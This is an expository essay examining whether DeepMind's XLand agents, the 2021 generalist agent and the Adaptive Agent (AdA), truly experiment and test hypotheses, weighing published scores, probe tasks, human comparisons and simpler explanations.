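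A player that makes this kind of sacrifice should score lower in its first trial when more trials are coming (0.2 instead of 0.4 in the example). AdA could behave this way, because its input includes the number of trials left. But its first-trial scores across the whole test set were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. The team suggests that making no early sacrifice may be the best policy for XLand 2.0, or that training may have discouraged such sacrifices because it counted the rewards of every trial and discounted the later ones.

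The first explanation is plausible because a player whose goal is to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet has no known solution to give up. The 0.4 becomes 0, so trying things out is worthwhile even with a single trial. Consistent with this, an agent that DeepMind trained only on single-trial episodes did as well as AdA in the first trial. Much of AdA's exploration probably didn't need the multi-trial objective, although repeated trials did give the agent a reason to remember what it had found.

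Training on more trials helped further. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials at test time, while those trained on up to 24 improved for longer, even without a larger memory. More memory without more training trials had no effect. The team concludes that longer episodes taught better strategies of exploration and refinement. Scores in later trials don't show which of the two improved, because finding a solution and refining it both raise the score.

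### Where the objective falls short

The calculation with the untried solution assumes that the player already knows how to use a discovery, which an agent early in training may not. Suppose that after finding the better solution, the agent repeats it in only a fraction c of later trials and otherwise gets the usual 0.4. The gain per later trial falls from 0.12 to 0.12c, so over six trials experimenting is worthwhile only if 0.6c exceeds 0.2, which means c must be above one third. Below that, training discourages exploration, and an agent that explores less makes fewer discoveries to practise using. It can end up never experimenting, even in a task where a skilled player would experiment.

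*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) avoids this by training two policies. The explore policy plays a series of trials with access to the full record of them. After some number of these trials, the exploit policy uses that record to play one more trial for reward. Training rewards the explore policy only for the returns of these later exploit trials. In the example, the 0.2 lost in the first trial wouldn't count against the explore policy, so experimenting would be worthwhile for any c above zero. At test time, the combined agent explores for a set number of trials and exploits for the rest.

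Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, kept a single policy and asked what conditions it needs to explore. They proposed that the environment must repeat, the agent must have memory, and it must get credit for later trials (which they call "episodes"). They trained a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to predict the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards, with no bonus for exploring. The training data came from random play, so their agent, unlike AdA, didn't depend on its own exploration to find rewards during training.

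The two tests were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that gives a reward of 1/t if the agent reaches it in t steps. After each trial, a new environment replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each lasted n trials on average. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did as well as random play, and 1 means it did as well as a player that already knows the answer. Unless a row gives another value, n is 30 and the memory holds 1,024 tokens, the units in which the model reads its record.

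| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| n = 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| n = 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later trials | About the same | 0.41 |

In the standard bandit setting, the agent beat Thompson sampling, a classical method that draws a plausible value for each arm based on the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Thompson sampling scored 0.61. When the agent had a memory of only 32 tokens, its score fell to −0.05.

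Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. But their main measure is total reward, which also depends on how well the agent uses what it finds. At n = 1, even Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.07. A score near zero in that setting shows that exploring didn't increase reward, but the agent may still have been exploring. An agent with too little memory to use its discoveries could also keep exploring and score near zero.

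In their third condition, the agent got no credit for later trials. Such an agent should never try the unknown solution in the earlier example, because 0.2 is less than 0.4. Surprisingly, the agent explored anyway on bandits and lost no appreciable reward. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its record, almost like random draws from the range of plausible values, an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In the example, about a fifth of the draws would value the unknown solution at 1, and the agent would then try it without regard to any later benefit. The agent's choices did vary at first and settle down with experience, which fits the idea, but Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical account of the mechanism. If they are right, a transformer can explore without having learned that exploring increases later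 reward. AdA is also built around a transformer, but it learns a policy as well as value estimates, so the effect may not carry over.

Credit for later trials raised the score on Frozen Lake from 0.41 to 0.67, but exploration was still patchy. In ten runs on one grid, the agent spent 85% of its timesteps in the first three trials on the starting square and the one next to it. Rentschler and Roberts call walking into walls the most significant kind of failure. In some runs the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

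## Experimentation by the 2021 XLand agent

DeepMind claimed that the 2021 agent experiments, and supported this with scores from thousands of held-out tasks and detailed descriptions of a few individual attempts. The scores show that the agent usually made some progress in unfamiliar games, but only the descriptions give any idea of how.

### A score of 112%

The agent of the fifth and last generation earned some reward in 95% of the held-out test tasks. Its normalised score was at least 82% on nine games in ten (the 10th percentile) and at least 112% on half of them (the median). (A chart in DeepMind's announcement has 94% for participation and 110% for the median.)

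A score can exceed 100% because it is measured against other agents rather than perfect play, which nobody knows how to calculate for most of these games. Stooke and colleagues used a fixed pool of agents from earlier in the project. For each goal, they found the mixture of these agents that does best against the toughest opposition from the same pool (a Nash equilibrium) and counted that mixture's return as 100%. The final agent wasn't in the pool, so it could do better than the mixture. For example, if the mixture gets 300 of the 900 possible points and the agent gets 336, the agent's score is 112%, even if a perfect player would get 700.

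The comparison pool was probably not very strong. It included a player that never moves, a player that acts at random, and agents trained only on simpler parts of XLand, such as games with a single predicate. The final agent scored highest in competitive games, games with many predicates, and tasks where several predicates had to change before it could earn any reward. Stooke and colleagues take this to mean that their method helped most with the hardest games. But agents trained only on single-predicate goals will struggle with longer ones, so the high scores may partly reflect the pool's weakness on those games.

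A firmer figure comes from the 42 handwritten tasks, on which the agent averaged 585 points. No player can earn more than 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible result.

Participation is a much more lenient measure. For example, the fourth- and fifth-generation agents both count as participating in a handwritten task called Stop Rolling, in which a sphere starts at the top of a slope and the agent earns points while the sphere is neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, and collected points during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw it back up the slope, blocked it with its body, and often pinned it against the wall for the rest of the attempt.

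### The tasks that nobody could solve

No agent ever scored in a few per cent of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues attributed nearly all of these failures to goals that required getting the co-player to hold an object or move onto a particular floor. In one further task, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. They judged that even a human couldn't solve these tasks and excluded them, so they reported 95% participation as participation in every test task that humans can solve.

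Stooke and colleagues don't describe any trials with human players, so the claim depends on their own judgement of what is possible. That judgement is easy to accept for the bug, but less so for the floors. In another handwritten task, King of the Hill, the agent pushes its co-player away from the hilltop, so players can at least push each other. The paper says only that getting a co-player onto a floor *can* be impossible. It is possible when the co-player is willing to move, as a later task about leading a follower shows.

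The excluded tasks are the ones in which an agent would have to find out how to influence another player. Without them, the record looks complete for exploring places and objects but provides little evidence about exploring other players.

### Three cubes

The best example of experimentation comes from a puzzle that the team wrote by hand. The agent is in a big open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube, and hardly anything else within reach. Its goal is

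near(black cube, purple cube) and near(yellow cube, purple cube) and not near(black cube, yellow cube)

The purple cube therefore has to lie between the other two, with more than a metre separating black from yellow.

The agent starts by bringing the cubes together. About 10 seconds in, it looks at the result, in which black and yellow are too close to each other, and moves the cubes around again. It continues like this until about 50 seconds in, when it happens on an arrangement that works, looks it over and leaves the cubes alone. If nothing moves during the remaining 70 seconds, the agent earns about 525 of the 900 points for that time.

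Stooke and colleagues call this a very hard exploration problem because the share of physical arrangements that satisfy the goal is far smaller than the share of predicate states that do. Cubes scattered around a large room are mostly far apart, so a player pressing buttons at random would be unlikely to bring all three together.

Once the cubes *are* together, though, luck goes a long way. Suppose we treat the cubes as points and drop the black and yellow ones at random within a metre of the purple one. They land more than a metre apart with probability

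3√3 / 4π ≈ 0.41.

Four independent tries would solve the puzzle about 88% of the time. The agent's real odds may well have been worse, since carrying cubes to the same place tends to bunch them up. Still, an agent could succeed within a minute without any notion of a line if it kept rearranging the cubes near each other. This fits the team's own description of the agent as stumbling on the answer.

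The fact that the agent stopped is more interesting than its shuffling of the cubes. An agent that rearranged the cubes without checking them would have kept going and, on the same rough odds, spoiled the arrangement on its next try more often than not. This agent looked at the cubes and then left them in place. That meets the definition of experimentation, acting on the world and checking the result, but it isn't evidence that any one rearrangement tested an idea.

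However, the network's value estimate (its prediction of future reward) stayed low after the agent stopped. If the agent had registered that its goal was met, the estimate should have been close to its maximum, since the agent didn't need to do anything more. The agent may have been unsure, because it had to use an image of 96 by 72 pixels to judge whether a gap was wider than a metre. The policy may also have learned to leave promising arrangements alone in situations where the value estimate was still poor. A single attempt also can't rule out that the agent stopped for some unrelated reason.

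### Recognising success

The agent's policy never receives the reward, so if the agent stops *because* it has succeeded, it must infer its success from the image and the goal text. Stooke and colleagues tested whether information about success is present inside the network.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers recorded 3,000 attempts at test tasks and picked 60 moments from each, for 180,000 moments in all. (The main text mentions 30,000 attempts.) At each moment they saved the activity of three parts of the network: the memory, the part that processes the goal, and the part that combines the two. For each part they trained a Kohonen network, which sorts similar patterns of activity onto a two-dimensional map, here with 900 cells, without using labels. After training, they checked how often the agent's goal was satisfied at the moments assigned to each cell.

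If the map separates satisfied from unsatisfied moments, the cell alone should be enough to guess which kind a moment is. The team scored these guesses by balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of satisfied moments guessed right + share of unsatisfied moments guessed right)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If the goal holds at only 10% of moments, always guessing "unsatisfied" is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The team counted a property as present if balanced accuracy reached 0.8.

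Being in a rewarding state passed this test, as did a stricter condition that also required the network to be right about every predicate in the option earning the reward. Being right about every predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing, did not pass in any of the three parts. The agent apparently tracks little beyond what matters for its current plan.

The 0.8 criterion is fairly loose. If 100 of 1,000 moments are satisfied and the guesses are right for 80% of each kind, they correctly flag 80 satisfied moments but also flag 180 unsatisfied ones, so fewer than a third of the flags are correct. But a flat map of 900 cells loses a lot of detail, and the network may well distinguish the two cases better than the map. The agent's ordinary scores also suggest this, because an agent that couldn't detect when its goal was met would keep undoing it.

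DeepMind also trained this ability directly. During training, the network had to predict whether each predicate in its goal was currently true, and the simulator supplied the right answers. The predictions fed into the part of the network that combines memory and goal, and from there into the policy. So the agent can recognise success without seeing reward, but it didn't learn to do so through exploration alone. Because this skill was supervised, the agent's trial and error may depend on goals being made of familiar predicates.

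### An improvised ramp

In another handwritten task, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. The program that generated the training worlds always made the playable area accessible, so the agent had never faced this problem.

At first the agent walks around the raised block, as if looking for the way up. Then it starts throwing objects about. Around five seconds in, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent uses its freeze gadget, which holds an object still for five seconds. A moment later the pyramid is in view, with the slab leading up to it, and the agent's value estimate rises sharply. It walks up the slab and reaches the pyramid.

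Stooke and colleagues suggest two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have had a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it was uncertain what to do. The researchers don't claim that it threw the slab to build a ramp.

These readings predict different behavior. An agent looking for a hidden ramp would look at the spot it has just uncovered, and would stop once it had moved everything. An agent with a habit of disturbing objects would throw them whether or not they could be hiding anything, and would do the same in other tasks where it is stuck. The team doesn't report either comparison. The habit would be unsurprising in a descendant of two generations that trained on self reward-play, which rewards changing the state of the goal, but ordinary reward could also have produced it if disturbing objects often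 helped.

The freezing looks more deliberate than the throwing because it came just when the slab was in a useful position. But this timing is weak evidence if the agent fires the gadget all the time, so we would need to know how often it freezes objects that are of no use.

The ramp was not an isolated success. DeepMind's announcement includes clips of the same agents using objects to reach the purple pyramid in several different ways. But the agent failed in tasks that required several ramps, one for each floor. Either luck or a real but unreliable ability to build ramps would easily explain this. If a useful ramp turns up in three attempts out of ten, for example, two in a row turn up in only about one attempt in eleven. The agent also never scored on a handwritten task that asked it to climb to a higher floor by using objects.

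### A co-player that follows

In the introduction to their paper, Stooke and colleagues describe a behaviour that sounds much like curiosity. They write that the agent seeks out another player "to gather information of its state irrespective of its goal". "Its goal" could mean the agent's goal or the other player's. If it means the agent's, the agent looks for information it may not need. If it means the other player's, the agent may just be checking on someone who could get in its way, whatever that player wants. The results section contains no measurement that would show which meaning is intended or how often the behaviour occurs.

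The agent fails at Make Follow, a task that requires it to find out how another player behaves. It earns points while its co-player stands on a particular floor, and the co-player's policy is to follow the agent. The agent could succeed by walking to that floor and waiting, but it can't see the co-player's goal, so it would have to notice that the co-player follows it. Stooke and colleagues say the only way to succeed is to experiment with the co-player's behaviour, "which our agent does not do". The agent never earned a point in the easy version or the hard one. It also failed at Sheep Herder, where it has to get another player to stand near a set of objects.

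The failure is surprising in one respect, because an agent wandering the arena at random with a follower behind it should eventually lead the follower across the right floor. The real agent either didn't explore even that much or didn't explore in the right places. A tendency to approach other players could make matters worse, because a follower has no reason to move when the agent is already beside it.

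Training had probably given the agent little practice at getting another player onto a floor, because the task filter would have rejected such tasks until the agent happened to beat the random player at one. The agent apparently learned to experiment with objects but didn't extend this approach to players.

### Mistakes with no way back

In some handwritten tasks, the agent has to lay an object across a gap to reach its target, and anything that falls into the gap can't get out. The agent scored in a task with a narrow gap but never in one with a wider gap. Stooke and colleagues report that it falls in and gets trapped. They suggest that it assumes it can't get trapped, which was always true in training because those worlds had no inescapable places.

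In the other cases, the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it arranges the cubes badly or a slab lands in the wrong place, it loses a few seconds and can try again. Trial and error works well under such conditions, and the agent had trained almost entirely under them. The chasm shows that the agent's way of exploring relies on this feature of its training worlds. It doesn't show that the agent can't experiment, since even a careful experimenter might not suspect a danger that it has never come across.

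The agent showed a different weakness in Find Cube With Teaser, a task where it can see the cube it needs from the start but can't walk straight to it. It never scored on this task, though it did score when it had to find a cube without this complication, and in a version where the visible target was a floor. Stooke and colleagues don't explain the failure. Perhaps the agent keeps heading for what it can see instead of looking for a way round.

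### Half an hour of extra training

Some of these failures went away with more training. Stooke and colleagues took the final agent and trained it further on individual handwritten tasks, for 100 million steps each, with no task filter and no tuning. They compared it with the same agent before the extra training and with a new agent that trained on the task from scratch for the same number of steps. As a share of the 900-point upper bound, the averages were:

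| Agent | Share of upper bound | Points |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 100 million steps | 9% | 81 |
| Final agent, no extra training | 39% | 351 |
| Final agent after 100 million more steps | 77% | 693 |

(The team also gives an average improvement of 340%. The overall average only about doubled, so this figure presumably averages the improvement on each task, and tasks with very low starting scores then count for a lot.)

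The new agents earned no reward on most tasks. The experienced agent did much better, and even learned to lead its follower in the easy version of Make Follow. It had failed before because it lacked the behaviour that would have revealed the solution, not because of any limit in its body or senses.

The extra training took about 30 minutes but covered 100 million steps, which is about 111,000 attempts, or roughly five months of continuous play at normal speed. The training algorithm changed the weights throughout. In Make Follow the agent had no success at first, so it presumably came across the floor by chance in one of these attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the successful behaviour more frequent. The result is useful for judging how well the earlier training prepares an agent to learn, but it isn't evidence that the agent can work out an unfamiliar situation within a two-minute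 attempt.

### A handful of attempts

The attempts with the cubes and the ramp are striking, but the team selected them. Stooke and colleagues don't say how many attempts they looked at before choosing these, how often the agent reshuffles objects across the 11,746 test tasks, or how often it stops at the right moment. DeepMind says such behaviours occur consistently but doesn't give a frequency.

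The team could easily have studied the three-cube room quantitatively, as it did hide and seek. For hide and seek, it saved 13 copies of the agent at different stages of training, paired every copy with every other and with itself, and ran each of the 169 pairings in 1,000 worlds. Both hiding and seeking improved steadily with training, although the copies had never trained against each other.

Such a study would also need to compare the agent with a baseline, most obviously a player that can grab and carry objects but moves them at random, and that stops when its goal is met. If the agent solved puzzles no faster than this player, its experimenting would amount to random disturbance plus the ability to recognise success. If it was faster, and especially if it avoided arrangements it had already tried, that would suggest a more organised search. The existing evidence supports random disturbance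 with recognition of success, and leaves open whether the agent's search is more organised than that.

Some outside readers were still impressed. In *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a detailed explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, 1a3orn wrote that the agents' generality was, as far as they knew, entirely unprecedented for reinforcement learning. The headline of *AN #159*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, was about building agents that "know how to experiment", which more or less accepts DeepMind's description without question. The newsletter's editor worked at DeepMind but gave personal views in it.

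1a3orn also pointed out that the goals in DeepMind's video are easier to understand than those in training, because people designed them around recognisable games. Viewers can therefore follow the agent's behaviour, but the video isn't a typical sample of it.

Other commentators were less enthusiastic. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, put "generally capable" in quotation marks and described the agents as behaving "somewhat competently". They suggested measuring how generalisation changes with problem complexity, which would be more informative than a list of successes. TechTalks' *Is DeepMind’s new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (2021) contrasted the announcement with the usual failure of reinforcement learning agents to generalise beyond their training domain.

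The harshest assessment came from a commenter on 1a3orn's post who had worked on reinforcement learning in simpler randomised environments. The commenter thought the approach would be prohibitively expensive to scale to the real world, partly because realistic worlds are so hard to design. The commenter also warned that agents are very good at exploiting flaws in physics simulators. This is a practical concern for an agent that throws things around until something works, because its solution may depend on such a flaw.

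## Hypothesis testing by the Adaptive Agent

The 2021 agent could solve a puzzle by shuffling cubes and checking the result. AdA's tasks are harder because they can hide the rules that create the object it needs. DeepMind calls AdA's approach to these tasks hypothesis-driven exploration. AdA's scores show that it learns something in one trial and uses it in the next, but methods much simpler than hypothesis testing could produce most of those scores.

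### What AdA sees and remembers

AdA receives an observation 7.5 times per second. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, it contains:

- a first-person image of 96 by 72 pixels, and whether AdA is holding an object, how far away and how firmly;
- the goal, as six numbers for the relation, the shape and colour of both objects, and whether there is a "not" in front;
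- up to 16 production rules, with any hidden parts masked;
- AdA's last action and last reward;
- the time left in the trial, and the number of trials left (exact up to five, then just "more than five").

A task can hide a whole rule, so that AdA's input shows only that the rule exists. It can hide an object, which then appears as something like "unknown object 1" in every rule that involves it. It can also hide the relation, so that the input shows which two objects matter but not whether they have to touch, be near each other or do something else.

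AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a type of transformer that stores and reuses its earlier internal states. At each step, each of its six layers compares the current state with 300 stored ones and gives the most weight to those it scores as most relevant. The 300 states cover 40 seconds, the length of the longest trial. Because stored states already contain information from earlier ones, the six layers together can in principle use information from up to 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps ago, or four minutes.

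AdA can learn while its weights stay fixed because its memory carries over between trials. Suppose two objects vanish when AdA brings them together in trial 1. Its memory then holds traces of the objects, the actions that joined them and the empty floor afterwards. In trial 2, AdA starts with the same view but a different memory, so the same weights can produce different actions.

### The pair that vanishes

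DeepMind's main example is a probe task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The player has to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube in the world at first. Two hidden rules apply, which we can write with letters in place of the actual objects:

touching(A, X) → black cube

touching(B, X) → nothing

Joining A and X produces the cube, but joining B and X destroys X, and the player can't make the cube without it. The layout makes the task harder by limiting visibility and including drops that the player can't climb back up.

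The paper illustrates the task with an episode of three 20-second trials. In trial 1 AdA combines the wrong pair, reaches the dead end and scores 0. In trial 2 it combines the right pair, picks up the black cube and scores 13. In trial 3 it makes the cube again by a better route and scores 16, because it holds the cube for longer. The objects reset between trials, so AdA loses only the rest of trial 1 to the wrong combination.

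A player acting at random could easily produce this sequence, even though it looks like an experiment followed by a conclusion. Suppose the world contains only A, B and X, and the player joins random pairs until something happens. Joining A and B does nothing, so the outcome depends on whether the player tries A with X or B with X first, and it succeeds half the time. Without any memory, it would also succeed half the time in the trial after a failure, so one recording of a failure followed by a success is weak evidence of learning.

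The averages are much better evidence. AdA's last-trial score on this task rises with the number of trials, and with eight trials it nearly matches that of a version of AdA that DeepMind fine-tuned (trained further) on the probe tasks. A player needs memory to improve across trials, but it doesn't need any idea of what the rules are. Given enough time, it would always succeed from trial 2 on if it avoided the pair that vanished and repeated the pair that worked.

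The behaviour that DeepMind calls hypothesis-driven consists of "trying out different combinations of objects" until AdA finds the solution or reaches a dead end. DeepMind reports the same pattern in many other probe tasks and has published videos of whole episodes. On the website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, it cautions that the videos show common patterns of behaviour and don't represent every episode. The website also includes videos of tasks that AdA can't solve.

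### Four tasks that start out the same

A better test comes from four probe tasks whose names all begin with "Same Signature". They share a world, a set of objects, a goal and the number of hidden rules, which is three. Only the rules themselves differ:

| Task | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Match Colours | Bring two objects of the same colour together to create the goal object; the other two rules are unnecessary |
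| Three Steps | Trigger all three rules |
| Two Dead Ends | Trigger one rule and avoid the other two, which make the task unsolvable |
| Destroy to Protect | Go near a black sphere to destroy it, then create a yellow cube; if the sphere is still there and has a clear line to the cube, both vanish |

AdA's input at the first step is the same in all four tasks, apart from the direction it happens to face, so it must start with the same action probabilities. Any systematic difference in its later behavior must come from the results of its actions. A player that ignored those results and triggered every rule it could would do well in Three Steps and badly in Two Dead Ends.

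DeepMind observed AdA trying different objects in Match Colours to find the right rule. DeepMind also tested AdA when it didn't have to find the rule itself. For one trial, a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's body and demonstrated the solution while AdA's memory recorded everything as usual, and then AdA took over. In Match Colours, AdA triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score. In Three Steps, it tended to remember only some of the rules, went on exploring, and did about as well as it did without a demonstration. In Destroy to Protect, it apparently didn't remember that the demonstrator had destroyed the sphere.

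A failure to explore doesn't fully explain AdA's trouble with longer solutions, because the demonstration had already shown it the answer. AdA may discover a rule and still be unable to use it as part of a longer sequence.

The four tasks would be well suited to studying how AdA chooses its experiments. One could record which objects it joins first and how soon its behaviour starts to differ between tasks. The team reports scores and typical behaviour, but not these choices.

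### Scores on new tasks

The largest test used the 1,000 generated single-player tasks, which had new combinations of goal and rules in new terrain. AdA's score on a task is its reward in the last trial divided by the best reward that an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks got in one trial. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as the fine-tuned agent.

| | One trial | 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
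| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The 20th percentile is the score that AdA reaches or exceeds on four-fifths of the tasks. More trials improved AdA's score on over 80% of tasks, and the gain from one trial to two was particularly large.

With only one trial, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks. This figure is hard to interpret because standing still may earn reward on tasks with negated goals, and DeepMind didn't compare AdA with a player that does nothing. The improvement over trials is more informative, because a player that already earns full reward can't improve with more trials.

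The agents trained on up to 24 trials kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes. To give them a longer memory, DeepMind stored only every fourth step, after a small recurrent network summarised the steps in between.

The team also trained a separate agent for games where two players share a goal. It adapted on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks when it played with a copy of itself, and the pair did much better than AdA did with a partner that acted at random. The agents divided up the work and sometimes passed objects over a wall. The 2021 agent never experimented with its co-player's behaviour, and it is hard to tell from these results whether AdA does, because a copy has the same habits and the same goal.

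### AdA and human players

DeepMind compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 single-player probe tasks. Most are puzzles with hidden rules, and a few are about navigation. In two, Don't Act and Don't Peek, the player earns reward from the start and loses it by touching or looking at the wrong object.

The human players first played 23 training tasks to get used to the controls and the physics. Each then played every probe task, in an order that differed from person to person. They played each probe task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials, because a person's memory can't be reset. After technical failures, an average of 19.3 results remained for each combination of task and number of trials. The players saw an 800 by 600 pixel image, which was sharper than AdA's, and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial. But they played over a network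 connection, and some complained of lag.

AdA had prepared for far longer, training for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at its normal speed. The comparison covers only how fast each player improves on a new task after its preparation.

Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the people. DeepMind's standard plot shows each reward divided by the fine-tuned agent's reward on the same task. A second plot adjusts for general differences between AdA and people, such as the lag, by subtracting each group's lowest score and dividing by its highest. AdA's adjusted curve lies above the human one, and the team concludes that AdA improves on at least as short a timescale as people do.

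But the adjusted version can mislead. Suppose one player scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with one, two and three trials, and another scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If we rescale each player's scores to run from 0 to 1, the first player gets 0, 1 and 1, and the second gets 0, 0.33 and 1. The first player's curve is higher only because that player stopped improving sooner.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's on most individual tasks, especially over the first few trials. This is good evidence that AdA adapts at a human pace in XLand. It doesn't show that AdA and people explore in the same way, because different methods can take the same time.

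The tasks that only people or only AdA could solve suggest how the two differ. People solved Spacer Tool, but AdA couldn't. In that task, the player has to get two objects close together, but they vanish if the player touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. DeepMind points out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that people couldn't, in which the player has to combine eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking them off. All the rules are visible in that version, so AdA's success probably reflects better control rather than better experimenting.

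### Memory, size and variety

DeepMind varied one part of the system at a time to see what adaptation depends on, usually training one agent per variant. Five training runs of the same 76-million-parameter agent had given similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

Adaptation depended heavily on the type of memory. In a comparison of three networks of equal size, a plain recurrent network, which has to compress the past into one running summary, failed to adapt. When given access to 64 stored states, taken eight steps apart, it reached most of the transformer's performance. AdA's method apparently relies on looking up particular moments, such as the one when a pair of objects vanished.

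Larger networks did better, and their advantage was greater with many trials than with one. Size therefore seems to help agents use experience more than it helps them play well on the first trial. The advantage depended partly on comparing agents after the same number of training steps. With the same total computation, a medium-sized network of 141 million parameters did best.

Agents also scored higher on new tasks when DeepMind trained them on a pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games) rather than 200 million (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games). The gap was wider for a larger network. This suggests that AdA needs a wide variety of training tasks to learn a method that works on new ones, and that large networks in particular overfit to a smaller pool.

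As AdA improved, the curriculum also gave it tasks that required more experimenting. Both of DeepMind's methods for selecting tasks started with simpler ones and moved to ones with more rules, which generally take more trial and error, though neither method measured difficulty directly.

In the experiment that bears most directly on hidden rules, DeepMind put all the games into a single empty room. The agents still had to work out which objects to combine, but no longer had to find their way around. DeepMind used 5,000 starting arrangements of objects to keep the number of tasks similar to that in a comparison with 4,000 different worlds. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones, whereas with 4,000 worlds, performance kept improving up to 75 million parameters, the largest size in that comparison.

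If larger networks were mainly better at working out rules, they should have had an advantage in the empty room as well. Some of their advantage in ordinary XLand may therefore come from better navigation. The large networks may also have overfitted to the monotonous room. The two sets of agents had different teachers too, so DeepMind couldn't attribute the difference to the worlds alone.

### Simpler explanations

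Three methods simpler than hypothesis testing might explain AdA's behaviour. It might try combinations in a fixed order, repeat whatever last earned reward, or follow a learned habit that works for XLand's rules and little else.

A probe task called 3 Spheres Jumbled shows how hard it is to separate these from hypothesis testing. There are three spheres, and holding one of them creates the goal object. The player can reach only one sphere in a 10-second trial, so it has to guess at first. The correct sphere stays the same from trial to trial. The table gives the chance of picking it in each trial for players that use different methods:

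| Method | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random every time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Repeat a success, otherwise choose at random | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Repeat a success, otherwise avoid only the last failure | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Go through the spheres in a fixed order and stay with a success | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rule out every sphere that has failed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

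The last two methods always give the same result here, so scores can't distinguish them. The method of avoiding only the last failure differs from them in the third trial. DeepMind averaged 50 runs for each task and number of trials, which should be enough to distinguish about 42 successes from 50. But the scores also depend on how fast AdA reaches the sphere and how well it handles it, so one would need to know which sphere it chose each time.

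With more objects, a player that tests hypotheses acts differently from one that tries pairs in a fixed order. It skips pairs that earlier results have made unlikely, while the fixed-order player moves on to the next pair after any failure, whatever the failed pair did. AdA clearly returns to solutions it has found, so its scores rule out a routine that ignores success altogether. They don't show whether AdA learns anything from a failure beyond which pair to avoid.

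DeepMind does argue against one version of the second explanation, in which AdA relies only on the previous trial. DeepMind takes the benefit of longer training episodes as evidence that AdA combines knowledge from many trials.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't quite establish it. The longest trials last 300 steps, so an agent near the end of one has to look back almost 600 steps to see all of the previous trial. Each layer of the standard memory stores only 300. The longest ordinary memory that DeepMind tested stores 700, and the version that keeps every fourth step covers 1,200. Part of the benefit could therefore come from seeing the whole previous trial. An agent could also keep improving for many trials by copying its last attempt and making it slightly faster each time.

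The third explanation is the hardest to rule out because nearly all of AdA's training tasks follow the generator's single pattern of rule chains, distractors and dead ends. An agent could learn to join objects when the one it needs is missing, keep whatever appears and avoid pairs that vanish. These habits would work on most of the 1,000 test tasks, which come from the same generator, and on many of the handwritten ones. They should fail when a task needs a different kind of experiment, as Spacer Tool does.

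A navigation task provides more direct evidence of habit. In Object Permanence: Yellow Cube, AdA sees a yellow cube at the start, loses sight of it, and then has to choose between two paths. The right-hand path leads to the cube. DeepMind's website reports that AdA tends to explore only the left path for several trials and earns nothing. AdA does better in an otherwise identical task with a black cube on the left, so the team suspects that it has learned to prefer black cubes or going left.

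An agent that tests hypotheses should not behave this way. After one failure on the left, it should try the right, as even a player that merely avoids its last failure would. A player that tossed a coin each time would go left three times in a row only one time in eight. AdA can take the right-hand path, since it reliably reaches the cube after watching one demonstration, but it doesn't find that path by exploring. The task has no hidden rules, though, so AdA may still be better at experimenting with objects than at searching paths.

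AdA's training settings may help explain such behaviour. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists a discount factor of 0.99 per timestep. With a discount factor that low, giving up reward to test the untried solution, as in the experiment described earlier, would not increase the agent's discounted return over any number of trials. This fits with AdA's unchanged first-trial scores. Exploration that brings reward within a few seconds can still increase the return, and most of AdA's experimenting with objects could be of that kind.

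### From beliefs to experiments

Research on other agents gives some reason to think AdA might do more than follow a habit. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues that meta-learning trains an agent to approximate Bayesian updating, so that it acts as if it revised the probability of each possible task after every observation.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) tests this idea on prediction and reinforcement learning tasks with known optimal solutions. The trained agents' predictions and actions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. Their internal states were also similar enough to those of the optimal agents that one could approximately simulate the other's computations. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) similarly interprets the memory of recurrent agents as a belief state, a summary of how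 likely each possible situation is.

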